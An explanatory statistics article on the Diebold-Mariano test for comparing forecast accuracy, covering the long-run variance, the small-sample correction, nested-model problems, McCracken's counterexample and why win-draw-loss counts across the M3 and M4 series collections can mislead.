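# Comparing two forecasting methods across many time series with the Diebold-Mariano test and win-draw-loss counts

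## What does it take to say that one forecasting method beats another?

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time, such as a country's inflation rate each quarter or a region's electricity demand each hour. A forecasting method uses the values up to some moment to predict later ones. The simplest method is the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. Exponential smoothing, a classical statistical method, uses weighted averages of past values, with more weight on recent ones. Among the most complex methods are large neural networks trained beforehand on many other series. To choose between two methods, researchers usually hold back some values, have both methods forecast them, and compare the errors.

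The Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, checks whether the difference in accuracy between two forecasts of one series is larger than chance would explain. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, counted more than 3,000 citations of the original paper by August of that year. Researchers with hundreds or thousands of series often run the test once on each and publish the number of series on which method A wins, loses and draws. Whether this tally can be read like a sports result depends on what each win, loss and draw represents, and explaining that requires some terms from forecasting and statistical testing.

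### Origins, horizons and losses

Every forecast has a forecast origin, the last moment whose data the method may use, and a horizon, written *h*, the number of steps from the origin to the forecast value. A forecast of March sales from data through January has a horizon of 2. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, distinguish two ways of arranging a trial. With a fixed origin, the researcher cuts the series once and scores the forecasts for the stretch after the cut, so a monthly series might supply one forecast at each horizon from 1 to 18. With a rolling origin, the researcher moves the cut forward step by step and makes new forecasts each time, which gives many forecasts at the same horizon. Because test values at one step then become training data at the next, careless handling can let future information leak into the fitting of a forecast.

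The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, and the loss is the penalty the researcher attaches to that error. Squared loss and absolute loss are the common choices, and they can rank two methods differently. Suppose method A misses by 2 on each of four occasions, while method B is right three times and misses by 5 once. B has the lower mean absolute error (1.25 against 2), but A has the lower mean squared error (4 against 6.25).

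Such reversals happen with real methods too. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model that Google released in August 2026, on simulated demand for goods that sell only occasionally, with about 70% of the values zero. On a measure built from absolute errors, the model's error was 21.7% to 26.5% below that of the best general-purpose method tested, but on a measure built from squared errors it lost at every series length. A forecast close to zero is nearly right most of the time, which keeps its absolute error low, whereas squared error is lowest on average for a forecast of the average demand, which is well above zero. A claim that one method is better therefore needs to state the loss used.

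To compare A with B, the researcher takes the difference between their losses at each test point *t*. This is the loss differential:

$$d_t = L(e_{B,t}) - L(e_{A,t})$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $e$ is the error. A positive loss differential favours A. Many papers, including Diebold's, subtract in the opposite order, so readers need to check the sign convention before interpreting a paper's results. Each series supplies *T* loss differentials, where *T* is the number of test points.

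### The M3 and M4 collections

Success on one series is weak evidence that a method is good in general, so forecasters have long tested their methods on large collections of series. The best known collections come from the M competitions, public contests that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues began in 1982. M3, whose results appeared in 2000, had 3,003 series: 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 of other kinds. M4 ran from January to May 2018 with 100,000 series: 48,000 monthly, 24,000 quarterly, 23,000 yearly, and the rest daily, hourly or weekly. The series come from business, industry, finance, macroeconomics and demography.

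Both collections are public, so new methods can be tested on the same data years later. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) describes M4 as one of the largest and most widely used benchmarks in the field. On 1,000 of its monthly series, Ebrahim and colleagues found that TimesFM-3 performed on par with the entries that had ranked fifth to seventh in the competition. Public availability is a drawback when testing pretrained models, because their training data may have included the test data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 count of 401 evaluation datasets, of which only about 6% were absent from the training data of all 22 pretrained models examined.

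The number of series in these collections, *N*, runs to thousands, but each series has only a short test stretch. *Improving forecasting by subsampling seasonal time series* (Li, Petropoulos and Kang, 2021) uses M4 data, which has 8 test values for each quarterly series, 18 for each monthly one and 48 for each hourly one. The series also come in different units, so a plain average of their errors would mostly reflect the series with the largest numbers. Researchers therefore scale the errors. The mean absolute scaled error, which M4 used, divides a method's mean absolute error on the test stretch by the average absolute change, in the earlier data, from one season to the same season a cycle later. A value of 1 means that the method's errors are, on average, as large as those changes.

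### When a lower error may be luck

Diebold opens his paper with an invented example about forecasting inflation in the United States. Method A takes its forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists, and method B takes them from the market prices of inflation-indexed bonds. Suppose we use squared-error loss, and the mean squared error over the sample is 1.80 for the survey and 1.92 for the bonds. The survey has the lower error in this sample, but that alone does not show that it forecasts inflation better.

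A lower error in one sample does not show that a forecasting method is better. The better method is the one with the lower expected loss, meaning its average loss if the same conditions continued forever, and a sample covers only a finite period. Even if two forecasts had identical expected losses, one would have a lower average loss in almost any sample, so Diebold asks whether the winner is "truly superior or merely lucky". Hewamalage and colleagues describe a case in which luck is the only possible explanation. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise, and in theory no method can do better than the naive forecast. If an elaborate method has a lower error on such a series, it does so by chance. Applied work now ordinarily includes this caution. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares forecasts for Canadian inflation and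 unemployment, introduces its Diebold-Mariano tests by remarking that a lower error does not by itself establish that one model is more accurate.

A statistical test starts from the null hypothesis that the two methods are equally accurate, meaning that the expected loss differential is zero, and compares the observed result with what would happen if that were true. In the inflation example, the mean loss differential is 1.92 minus 1.80, or 0.12 in the survey's favour. Whether 0.12 is a lot depends on how much the differentials vary from quarter to quarter and on how many quarters there are. Diebold gives neither figure, so suppose the differentials have a standard deviation of 0.6 and are independent across quarters, and treat their mean as normally distributed. Two equally accurate forecasts would then have mean losses at least 0.12 apart, in either direction, about 32% of the time over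 25 quarters and about 4.6% of the time over 100 quarters.

Those percentages are p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is two-sided if it counts gaps in both directions. The calculation assumes that the two forecasts are equally good, so a p-value cannot be the probability that they are, though it is easily mistaken for that.

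The researcher rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below the significance level, often 5%. At that level, the survey's lead of 0.12 is significant after 100 quarters but not after 25.

Any such rule can make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own measure. The size of a test is how often it rejects a null hypothesis that is true. It should equal the significance level, so that a 5% test rejects a true null 5% of the time, but this holds only if the test estimates the scatter correctly. If good quarters for the survey tend to follow one another, a test that treats quarters as independent will understate the uncertainty and reject too often. Most of the technical content of the Diebold-Mariano statistic is there to account for this dependence.

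Power is how often the test rejects a null hypothesis that is false. Suppose the survey really is better, with an expected advantage of exactly 0.12. With the same scatter, a 5% test would detect this advantage in only about 17% of samples of 25 quarters and about 52% of samples of 100. Detecting it in 98% of samples would require 400 quarters, or a century of data, in each. The test can therefore easily miss a real but modest advantage, so a nonsignificant result is poor evidence that two methods are equal.

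Even a long sample can leave a test with too little power. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared groups of neural networks with the naive forecast of the S&P 500 share index over 966 trading days and found no significant difference, which the paper attributes to a lack of power rather than to equal accuracy. At the other extreme, Ebrahim and colleagues planned to run the Diebold-Mariano test on their real series but dropped it because three rolling origins per series would have given it no power.

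### Three questions about a collection

On a single series, once the loss and the horizon are fixed, "A beats B" means that A has the lower expected loss. Over a collection of series, the phrase is ambiguous. A manager responsible for one product cares whether A is better on that product's series. Someone recommending a default method to strangers, each with a single series, might care most about how many series A is better on. A retailer that forecasts every product with one method, and bears the cost of all the errors together, needs to know whether A is better on average. The answers can differ, since A may be slightly better on nine series and far worse on the tenth. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for pretrained and classical forecasting models, therefore reports both a win rate and a skill score, which measures how much a model reduces error relative to a baseline.

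A table of wins, draws and losses from Diebold-Mariano tests does not give an exact answer to any of the three questions. A win is a series on which A was significantly better, a loss is one on which A was significantly worse, and everything else is a draw. Each result comes from a test that sometimes finds a difference where there is none and often misses real differences, and the totals do not show which series were wins, draws or losses. The table also does not show the average advantage, because every win counts as one, whatever its size.

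The number of wins is also a poor guide to the number of series on which A is better. Using the inflation figures again, suppose there are 1,000 separate series, each with 25 test points, and A has a true advantage of 0.12 on every series. The expected result is about 170 wins, one or two losses and nearly 830 draws, although A is better on all 1,000. A count of raw wins, the series on which A's average loss is lower whether or not the difference is significant, would come closer, at about 840. But if the two methods were equally accurate, raw wins would split roughly 500 to 500 purely by chance.

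Li and colleagues published a table of this kind for 24,959 quarterly series from the M1, M3 and M4 competitions. They compared ordinary exponential smoothing with a variant that also forecasts from selected quarters of each year and averages the results. The variant won on 15.3% of the series, lost on 18.6% and drew on 66.1%, although its mean scaled error over the same series was slightly lower, at 1.160 against 1.165.

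## How does the Diebold-Mariano test compare two forecasts of one series?

For one series, the researcher takes the *T* loss differentials, all at the same horizon, and divides their mean by its estimated standard error. A ratio far from zero is evidence that one forecast has the lower expected loss.

The test that Diebold and Mariano (1995) proposed in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* requires few assumptions about the loss or the errors. The loss need not be squared error, and it can penalise forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low. The errors need not be normally distributed or average zero, and they can be correlated over time. They can also be correlated between the two methods, and usually are. When a fuel price jumps unexpectedly, for example, both forecasts are too low. Subtracting one method's loss from the other's removes much of this shared loss. Treating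 the two sets of losses as unrelated samples would usually overstate the uncertainty about the difference between them.

Diebold and Mariano wrote the paper in the summer of 1991, while Diebold was visiting the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, which issued a first version, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I* (1991), that September. The journal *Econometrica* rejected the paper after a long delay. Diebold recalls a quarter-page report whose writer could not see why anyone would care about the subject. The *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* published the paper in 1995 and reprinted it in 2002 as one of the ten most influential papers from the journal's first twenty years. *Econometrica* published an extension of the test in 1996 and, later, much of the debate about what the test can show.

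### From the differentials to a statistic

The mean loss differential is

$$\bar d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t$$

and under the null hypothesis of equal accuracy its expected value is zero. How far it strays from zero by chance depends on the variance of the differentials and on whether neighbouring differentials move together. Write $\gamma_0$ for the variance and $\gamma_j$ for the autocovariance at lag *j*, which is the covariance between differentials *j* steps apart. The variance of the mean is then

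$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{1}{T}\left[\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{T}\right)\gamma_j\right]$$

The 2 appears because each pair of time points occurs in both orders when we square the sum. The weight $1-j/T$ appears because a stretch of *T* points has only $T-j$ pairs at lag *j*. If the autocovariances fade within a few lags and *T* is large, the weights that matter are close to 1, and the bracket is close to the long-run variance, $\omega^2=\gamma_0+2\sum_{j\ge 1}\gamma_j$. For independent differentials, this is the ordinary variance. Positive autocovariances make it larger, which is how the statistic allows for good periods that follow one another.

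Nobody can estimate every autocovariance from *T* points, so the sum has to stop somewhere. Diebold and Mariano stop it at lag $h-1$. To see why, take monthly forecasts with a horizon of 2. The January forecast of March cannot foresee the surprises of February and March. The February forecast of April cannot foresee those of March and April, so the two errors share the March surprise and are correlated. The March forecast of May misses only what happens in April and May, and shares nothing with the forecast made in January. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, give the general version. The error of the best possible linear *h*-step forecast is a weighted sum of the *h* shocks that arrive after the origin:

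$$e_{t+h}=\varepsilon_{t+h}+b_1\varepsilon_{t+h-1}+\dots+b_{h-1}\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Two such errors with target dates *h* or more steps apart have no shock in common. If the shocks are independent, the loss differentials are uncorrelated at those lags too, which leaves $h-1$ autocovariances to estimate:

$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j,\qquad \hat\gamma_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=j+1}^{T}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-j}-\bar d)$$

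At a horizon of 1 the sum is empty and only the variance remains. The Diebold-Mariano statistic is the mean divided by its estimated standard error:

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/T}}$$

As *T* grows, the distribution of this ratio under the null hypothesis approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Values beyond 1.96 in either direction then occur 5% of the time. Because *d* is B's loss minus A's, a ratio above 1.96 counts as a win for A, one below −1.96 counts as a loss for A, and anything between is a draw.

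The cutoff at $h-1$ comes from a property of ideal forecasts, and real forecasts are seldom ideal. A method that reacts too slowly to change will make similar errors several periods in a row, even at a horizon of 1. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, point out that when calm and volatile periods alternate, as in financial data, the differentials are also correlated at further lags, which the sum must include.

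Small correlations matter because they add up across lags. At a horizon of 12, a correlation of 0.1 at each of the 11 lags makes the long-run variance 3.2 times the ordinary variance, and the standard error 79% larger. Diebold and Lopez note that this problem sometimes disappears, because the correlation in both methods' errors may come from the same overlapping shocks and cancel in the differential.

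### The stationarity assumption and the regression form

Diebold requires only one assumption for the normal limit, that the differentials are covariance stationary. This means that their expected value is the same at every time point, the covariance between any two depends only on how far apart in time they are, and their variance is finite and greater than zero. Because the assumption is only about the differentials, the researcher does not have to assume anything about how either forecast was produced.

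Diebold concedes that no economic series satisfies this assumption exactly, but gives several reasons to accept it as an approximation. Forecasters try to remove predictable patterns from their errors, which tends to make the errors more stable. Both methods may also share any instability that remains. If A's loss is $x_t$ plus a stable part and B's loss is the same $x_t$ plus another stable part, then $x_t$ cancels from the difference, even if it drifts without limit. Researchers can also check the assumption by plotting the differentials, computing their autocorrelations and testing for trends and breaks.

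The Diebold-Mariano test can be unreliable when the mean difference between the two forecasts' losses changes over time. Suppose A is better in the first half of the sample and B is better by the same amount in the second half, so that they are equally accurate on average. This shift looks like strong autocorrelation and inflates the estimated long-run variance. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that in such cases the standard test's size, the probability that it rejects equal accuracy when the forecasts are equally accurate, falls to zero in large samples. The test can also lose power to detect a real difference.

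There is an equivalent way to run the test that needs only standard regression software. Regress the differentials on a constant:

$$d_t=\mu+u_t$$

The least-squares estimate of $\mu$ is the mean differential, and the *t*-statistic on $\mu$ is the Diebold-Mariano statistic, provided the software uses standard errors that allow for autocorrelation and changing variance. These standard errors come in several versions, so two researchers with the same data can report somewhat different statistics. Many programs use the Bartlett version, which gives higher lags less weight.

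The regression form also makes the test easy to extend. Diebold suggests adding a variable for the business cycle. If this variable equals 1 in recessions and 0 otherwise, the constant measures A's advantage outside recessions, and the coefficient measures how much that advantage changes in a recession. The extended regression can detect that a method is better in one state and worse in the other, even though the plain test might return a draw.

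### The correction for short samples

The normal approximation applies when *T* is large. With few test points, the uncorrected statistic is too large on average, mainly because its variance estimate uses the scatter of the differentials around their sample mean, which is closer to them than the true mean is.

In a simple case we can work out the size of this bias. Suppose the differentials are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. The average value of $\hat\gamma_0$ is then $\sigma^2(1-1/T)$. The average value of $\hat\gamma_j$ is $-\sigma^2(T-j)/T^2$, slightly negative although the true autocovariance is zero. Adding the variance and twice the first $h-1$ autocovariances gives

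$$E(\hat\omega^2)=\sigma^2\cdot\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}$$

The fraction is less than 1, so on average the estimate is too low. Multiplying the statistic by the square root of the same fraction offsets the shortfall. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed this correction:

$$DM^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}}\;\times\;DM$$

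They also replaced the normal distribution with Student's *t* distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, so the statistic must be larger to be significant. At a horizon of 1, the two changes together turn the test into the ordinary one-sample *t*-test.

The size of the correction depends on the horizon as well as on *T*. With 100 test points, the factor is 0.995 for one-step forecasts, which changes little, but 0.885 for twelve-step forecasts. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* applies both changes to its Canadian inflation and unemployment forecasts, citing the small number of test points, especially at the twelve-month horizon.

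### Twelve differentials, worked through

Suppose a series supplies these twelve loss differentials, in order of time:

4, −1, 3, 2, −2, 5, 1, 0, 3, −1, 4, 0

Their mean is 1.5, so A has the lower average loss. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 59, and dividing by 12 gives a variance of 4.917. Now put the same twelve values in a different order:

4, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, −2

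The second ordering has the same mean and variance, but high values are next to high values and low values are next to low ones. The products of neighbouring deviations add up to 45.75, so the lag-1 autocovariance is 3.813. In the table, the first ordering represents one-step forecasts and the second represents two-step forecasts.

| Step | First order, *h* = 1 | Second order, *h* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
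| Mean differential | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Variance | 4.917 | 4.917 |
| Lag-1 autocovariance | does not enter | 3.813 |
| Long-run variance | 4.917 | 12.542 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.640 | 1.022 |
| Uncorrected statistic | 2.34 | 1.47 |
| Correction factor | 0.957 | 0.874 |
| Corrected statistic | 2.24 | 1.28 |
| 5% critical value (11 degrees of freedom) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Result | A wins | Draw |

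A has the same average advantage in both columns. It wins in the first because the twelve differentials count as twelve separate pieces of evidence, and draws in the second because neighbouring differentials contain much of the same information.

The win is narrow. If the last differential in the first ordering were −1 instead of 0, the corrected statistic would be 2.05 and the series would count as a draw. The correction also narrows the margin by raising the p-value from about 1.9%, for the uncorrected statistic of 2.34, to about 4.6%.

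The result also depends on the researcher's settings. At a horizon of 1, the formula does not depend on the order of the values, so mistakenly running the second ordering with *h* = 1 would also give 2.24 and a win. Bartlett weights would halve the weight on the lag-1 autocovariance and give an uncorrected statistic of 1.76 instead of 1.47. The first ordering gives no statistic at *h* = 2, because its negative autocovariance makes the estimated long-run variance −1.79.

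In the second ordering, the differentials fall almost steadily from 4 to −2. This could be ordinary autocorrelation around a constant mean, or it could mean that A was better early on and B became better later, in which case the assumption of a constant expected differential is false. Twelve points are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Forecasts or models?

The test compares forecasts without using any information about where they came from. Diebold considers this its main virtue, because many forecasts come from commercial suppliers who keep their models secret, and others come from surveys, market prices or expert judgement, with no model behind them. Most researchers who use the test, however, want to know whether one model describes the series better than another. Diebold accepts some of the blame for this, since he and Mariano speculated briefly about comparing models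 in the closing remarks of their 1995 paper.

Suppose A forecasts with a regression whose coefficients are estimated from *R* past observations. A's forecast errors then come from both the unpredictable part of the series and the errors in the coefficients. In his 1996 extension of the test, published in *Econometrica*, the economist Kenneth West compared models with their coefficients at their population values, the values that the estimates would approach with unlimited data. The null hypothesis is that the two models would be equally accurate with those coefficients. This hypothesis excludes the errors in the estimated coefficients, but they still affect the forecasts, so the variance in the test has to allow for them.

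Errors in the estimated coefficients sometimes do no harm. Diebold and Lopez observe that West's statistic and the ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic become identical as the estimation period grows long relative to the test period. The errors also matter little when the researcher fits a regression by least squares and scores it by squared error. Least squares estimates the coefficients that minimize expected squared error, and near that minimum a small mistake in the coefficients barely changes the expected loss. In other cases, the correct variance depends on details of the models and how the researcher fitted them.

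The hardest case is a pair of nested models, where one model is a special case of the other. A common example sets a forecast of no change against a regression that contains no change as the case where all its coefficients are zero. Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, show what goes wrong. Let *y* be the change in an exchange rate, let B always forecast zero, and let A forecast *f* from a regression. Under squared error the loss differential is

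$$d=y^2-(y-f)^2=2yf-f^2$$

If the change is unpredictable, $2yf$ averages zero but $-f^2$ is never positive, so the expected differential is negative and A tends to lose. A's estimated coefficients differ from their true values of zero, and this error adds noise to each forecast. In the simplest case, where A forecasts the average of the last *R* changes, the noise raises its expected squared error by a fraction $1/R$, which is 10% for ten observations and 1% for a hundred.

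Clark and West simulated series in which the larger model's extra terms had no predictive value. With 120 observations for estimation and 144 forecasts, the no-change forecast had the lower mean squared error in 90.3% of the simulations. They ran the ordinary test one-sided, for evidence in favour of the larger model. At a 10% significance level, the test rejected the null hypothesis in 2% of samples with 48 forecasts and in less than 1% of samples with more.

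Clark and West also simulated series in which the larger model did have predictive content. With 144 forecasts, the ordinary test detected it only 8.7% of the time. They therefore add $f^2$ back to each differential before testing. The adjusted test detected the same predictive content 47.9% of the time, and its size stayed near the intended level, between about 6% and 9% in their simplest design. In real data, the no-change forecast had the lower squared error for three of four dollar exchange rates, including the Swiss franc. After the adjustment, Clark and West still rejected unpredictability at the 5% level for the franc, and also for the Canadian dollar.

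The adjusted test shows that interest rates contain some information about the franc, but the regression still produced worse forecasts of the franc than the smaller model in this sample. A table that counts significant results from adjusted tests as wins for the larger model would therefore include series on which its forecasts were worse.

The normal limit also fails for nested models. If the smaller model is correct, the two models make identical forecasts at the population coefficients, so every differential is zero. The variance is then zero too, but Diebold's assumption requires it to be positive. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) explains that either the numerator of the ratio or both the numerator and denominator shrink to zero as the sample grows, depending on the variance estimator, so the normal table no longer applies.

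In 2001, Todd Clark and Michael McCracken worked out a replacement theory in which the limiting distribution is not normal. Others have tried to keep the normal distribution. Pitarakis (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments*, uses the same squared-error differentials to build a statistic whose variance does not shrink to zero. The 2023 paper does the same for a related hypothesis, that combining the larger model's forecast with the smaller model's would bring no improvement.

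Diebold responds that researchers who want to compare models should not split their data. A test that fits each model on one part of the sample and scores it on another discards information, while established methods use the whole sample. For two nested linear regressions with normal errors, the classical *F*-test is the most powerful choice if the larger model is correctly specified. For larger sets of models, researchers can use information criteria, which compare fit after penalizing each extra parameter.

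Diebold argues that in large samples the penalties already guard against overfitting, the tendency of a flexible model to fit accidents of the sample. Many researchers hold data back for the same purpose, but this can make the problem worse, because a researcher can try several split points and report the most flattering. Diebold still sees a use for comparisons on held-back data in studying particular episodes, such as which model did better in recessions. Even then, the researcher should use the data as first published, since statistical agencies later revise most macroeconomic figures.

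### The case for testing whole methods

Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White (2003) argue in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* that we should evaluate the forecasting method, meaning the model together with its estimation procedure and the stretch of data used for estimation, rather than bare forecasts or ideal models. Their null hypothesis uses the coefficients the forecaster actually had, including their estimation errors. This matters to a forecaster choosing what to use next month, because a good model can forecast badly if its many parameters are hard to estimate. West's test would tend to favor a large, correct model over a small, wrong one, while theirs may favor the small one if its coefficients are precise enough to make up for what it leaves out.

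On this view, the result that troubled Clark and West is correct, because a larger model that adds only noise does forecast worse, and a test of forecast accuracy should detect that. The problem of degenerate variance also disappears. Giacomini and White assume that the forecaster estimates the coefficients from a limited window of past data, such as the latest 120 months. The coefficients therefore never converge to their population values, and the two forecasts stay different. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) accordingly divides the field into one approach that follows West and another that follows Giacomini and White.

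Giacomini and White also proposed a stricter null hypothesis, that nothing known at the forecast origin helps to predict which forecast will be more accurate. Under squared error this is a remarkably narrow condition. Write $f_A$ and $f_B$ for the forecasts and *m* for the expected value of the series given everything known at the time. The expected differential is then

$$(f_A-f_B)(2m-f_A-f_B)$$

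which is zero only if the forecasts are identical or *m* lies exactly halfway between them. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, examine when this can happen.

McCracken (2020), whose paper has the same main title as Giacomini and White's, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, illustrates how strange the condition is. If it held for the inflation forecasts of Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan, expected inflation would have to equal the average of the two forecasts every month. The condition could not then also hold for Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs unless Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan always issued the same forecast. Yet all three banks could easily be equally accurate on average, which is the hypothesis that an ordinary Diebold-Mariano test checks.

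### McCracken's counterexample

Even when the null hypothesis of equality on average is true, the statistic can grow without limit as test points accumulate. McCracken (2020) gave an example in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, a note in *Econometrica*. McCracken (2019) had already set out the algebra in a working paper also titled *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*.

Suppose each value of a series is 0.2 plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Method B always forecasts zero, so its expected squared error is $1+0.2^2=1.04$. Method A forecasts every later value with the average of the first 25. That average has a variance of 1/25 around the true mean, so A's expected squared error is also $1+0.04=1.04$, and the two methods are equally accurate.

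In any actual run, though, the average of the first 25 values fixes A's forecast. If that average is 0.25, A's expected squared error from then on is 1.0025 and it is permanently better than B. If it is 0.5, A's expected squared error is 1.09 and it is permanently worse. A is better in about 68% of possible histories and worse in the other 32%, but its disadvantage can be larger when it is worse, so the two methods are equally accurate on average across histories. Because the difference within each run is permanent, a long enough test will find a significant difference every time, in one direction or the other.

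The differentials in this example are covariance stationary, with a variance of 0.3232 and an autocovariance of 0.0032 at every lag. The correlation is only 1%, but it does not shrink as the lag grows, so the sum that defines the long-run variance is infinite. After 1,000 test points, the mean differential has a true standard deviation of about 0.059, whereas the formula for one-step forecasts gives about 0.018.

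The example refutes both Diebold's claim that covariance stationarity is enough and Giacomini and White's claim that their theory covers coefficients estimated once and never updated. Diebold and Lopez had included the missing condition in 1995, when they required the differentials to have short memory, meaning that values far apart in time are nearly unrelated.

The rejection is false if the researcher is asking about A's procedure, averaged over all the sets of 25 values it might have started from. If the researcher is instead choosing between zero and the particular number A uses, the rejection is correct, because one of the two really is better. When a researcher fits a method once on the early part of a series and scores it on the rest, a significant result therefore applies to the fitted forecaster and may not hold for the same method fitted to a different stretch of the series.

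Re-estimating on a rolling window removes the permanent luck, since A's average keeps changing. It creates a milder problem, because forecasts made from overlapping windows share data. McCracken shows that with a window of *R* observations, even one-step differentials are correlated up to lag $R-1$, although the usual rule for one-step forecasts includes no lags. In simulations of this case, the size of a 5% test was mostly between 3% and 7% at a horizon of 1, but it reached 20% in small samples at longer horizons.

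### A test for forecasts of unknown origin

West's corrections need information that outside evaluators often lack. For example, contributors to the Survey of Professional Forecasters are anonymous, so outsiders don't know what models they use or how much data they use to estimate them. In *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) present a way to test whether models are equally accurate without this information.

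Their simulations show how much the estimation method can affect the test. In one design, the series depends equally on two predictors and each method uses one of them, so by symmetry neither is better. Each method estimates its coefficient with instrumental variables, a technique for predictors correlated with the regression's error term. At a 5% significance level, the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test rejected the true null hypothesis in 14.8% of samples with 500 observations for estimation and 50 test points, and in 45.6% of samples with 100 observations for estimation and 300 test points. In another design, the methods used lasso and ridge regression, which shrink coefficients towards zero, and the rejection rate reached 27.6%. When the methods used ordinary least squares, the rejection rates were close to the 5% level, between 4.2% and 7.4%.

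The new test replaces the single mean over all *T* differentials with many means over short windows. The evaluator chooses a window length of about $0.3\,T^{0.65}$, which is 12 for 300 test points, and averages the differentials over every run of that many consecutive points. The evaluator then divides each average by its standard error, and the test statistic is the largest absolute value among these ratios.

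After a suitable rescaling, the maximum of many roughly normal quantities approaches a Gumbel distribution, a standard law for extreme values, and the 5% critical value is 3.66. Short windows help because an average of 12 differentials is so noisy that the errors in the coefficients, which depend on the much longer estimation sample, are small by comparison. Over the full 300 points, the noise averages out and the errors in the coefficients become visible.

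The new test only partly prevents false rejections in samples of realistic length. In the instrumental-variable design with 100 observations and 300 test points, it still rejected a true null hypothesis in 15.1% of samples, about a third of the ordinary test's rate. It also loses some power to detect a small advantage that lasts through the whole sample, which a full-sample mean detects best, but it can detect short episodes of better accuracy. Applied to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, it showed that the survey beat simple statistical forecasts mainly in recessions and that their accuracy differed little in calmer times.

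A rejection by this test is harder to count as a win or a loss. The null hypothesis is that the two forecasts are equally accurate at every time point, so a single window in which A was more accurate is enough to reject it, even if B was more accurate over most of the series.

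## When does the test give a wrong verdict on a single series?

The test can declare a win or a loss between two equally accurate methods, or a draw when one method is clearly better. Either mistake often comes from a poor estimate of the long-run variance. An estimate that is too low makes false wins and losses common, while one that is too high leads the test to declare draws despite real differences.

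### Too few test points

The usual critical value, 1.96, is for a known long-run variance. The researcher has to estimate that variance from the same *T* differentials, and the estimate is noisy when *T* is small. The correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold offsets only the average underestimate of the variance when the differentials are independent, not the larger underestimate from ignoring autocorrelation.

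Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, simulated data in which one-step forecasts from a regression and a constant forecast of zero were equally accurate. They gradually raised the autocorrelation of the noise in the series from 0 to 0.8. The standard formula for one-step forecasts does not account for this autocorrelation. At 0.8, a 5% test using this formula rejected the true null hypothesis of equal accuracy in 13% of samples with 120 test points, and more often with 40. Including autocovariances with Bartlett weights reduced the excess rejections but did not eliminate them.

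A better remedy is to use critical values that allow for the noise in the variance estimate. Bartlett weights decline with the lag and reach zero at a lag *M*, called the bandwidth. In the usual theory, *M* becomes a negligible fraction of *T* as the sample grows, and the estimate converges to the true variance. The econometricians Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang instead held the fraction $b=M/T$ fixed. The estimate then stays random however large *T* becomes, and the critical values take that randomness into account. For a two-sided 5% test with Bartlett weights, the fixed-*b* critical value is approximately

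$$1.96+2.9694\,b+0.4160\,b^2-0.5324\,b^3$$

With 128 test points and a bandwidth of 5, this gives a critical value of 2.08 instead of 1.96. With 40 points and a bandwidth of 6, it gives 2.41, and when the bandwidth equals *T* it gives 4.81.

The fixed-*m* approach instead breaks the differentials down into cycles of different lengths and estimates the variance by averaging the strength of the *m* slowest, because slow swings make the mean uncertain. Each cycle has a sine part and a cosine part, which act as two nearly independent measurements of the variance, so the statistic follows a *t* distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom. For 40 test points, Coroneo and Iacone set *m* to 3, which makes the 5% critical value 2.45.

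Both approaches kept the size close to 5% in the simulations, and with 120 points they lost little power. The researcher still has to choose *M* or *m*, and a larger *M* or a smaller *m* brings the size closer to the intended level but makes real differences harder to detect.

These choices change verdicts on real forecasts. Coroneo and Iacone compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a forecast of no change. For the current quarter's unemployment rate, over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016, the standard statistic was 2.83, a clear win for the survey. But neighbouring differentials had a correlation of 0.67, mainly because the no-change forecast made similar errors several quarters in a row. With Bartlett weights the statistic fell to 1.81, which is a draw. For unemployment three quarters ahead, the Bartlett statistic was 2.04, which is a win for the survey with a critical value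 of 1.96 but a draw with 2.41.

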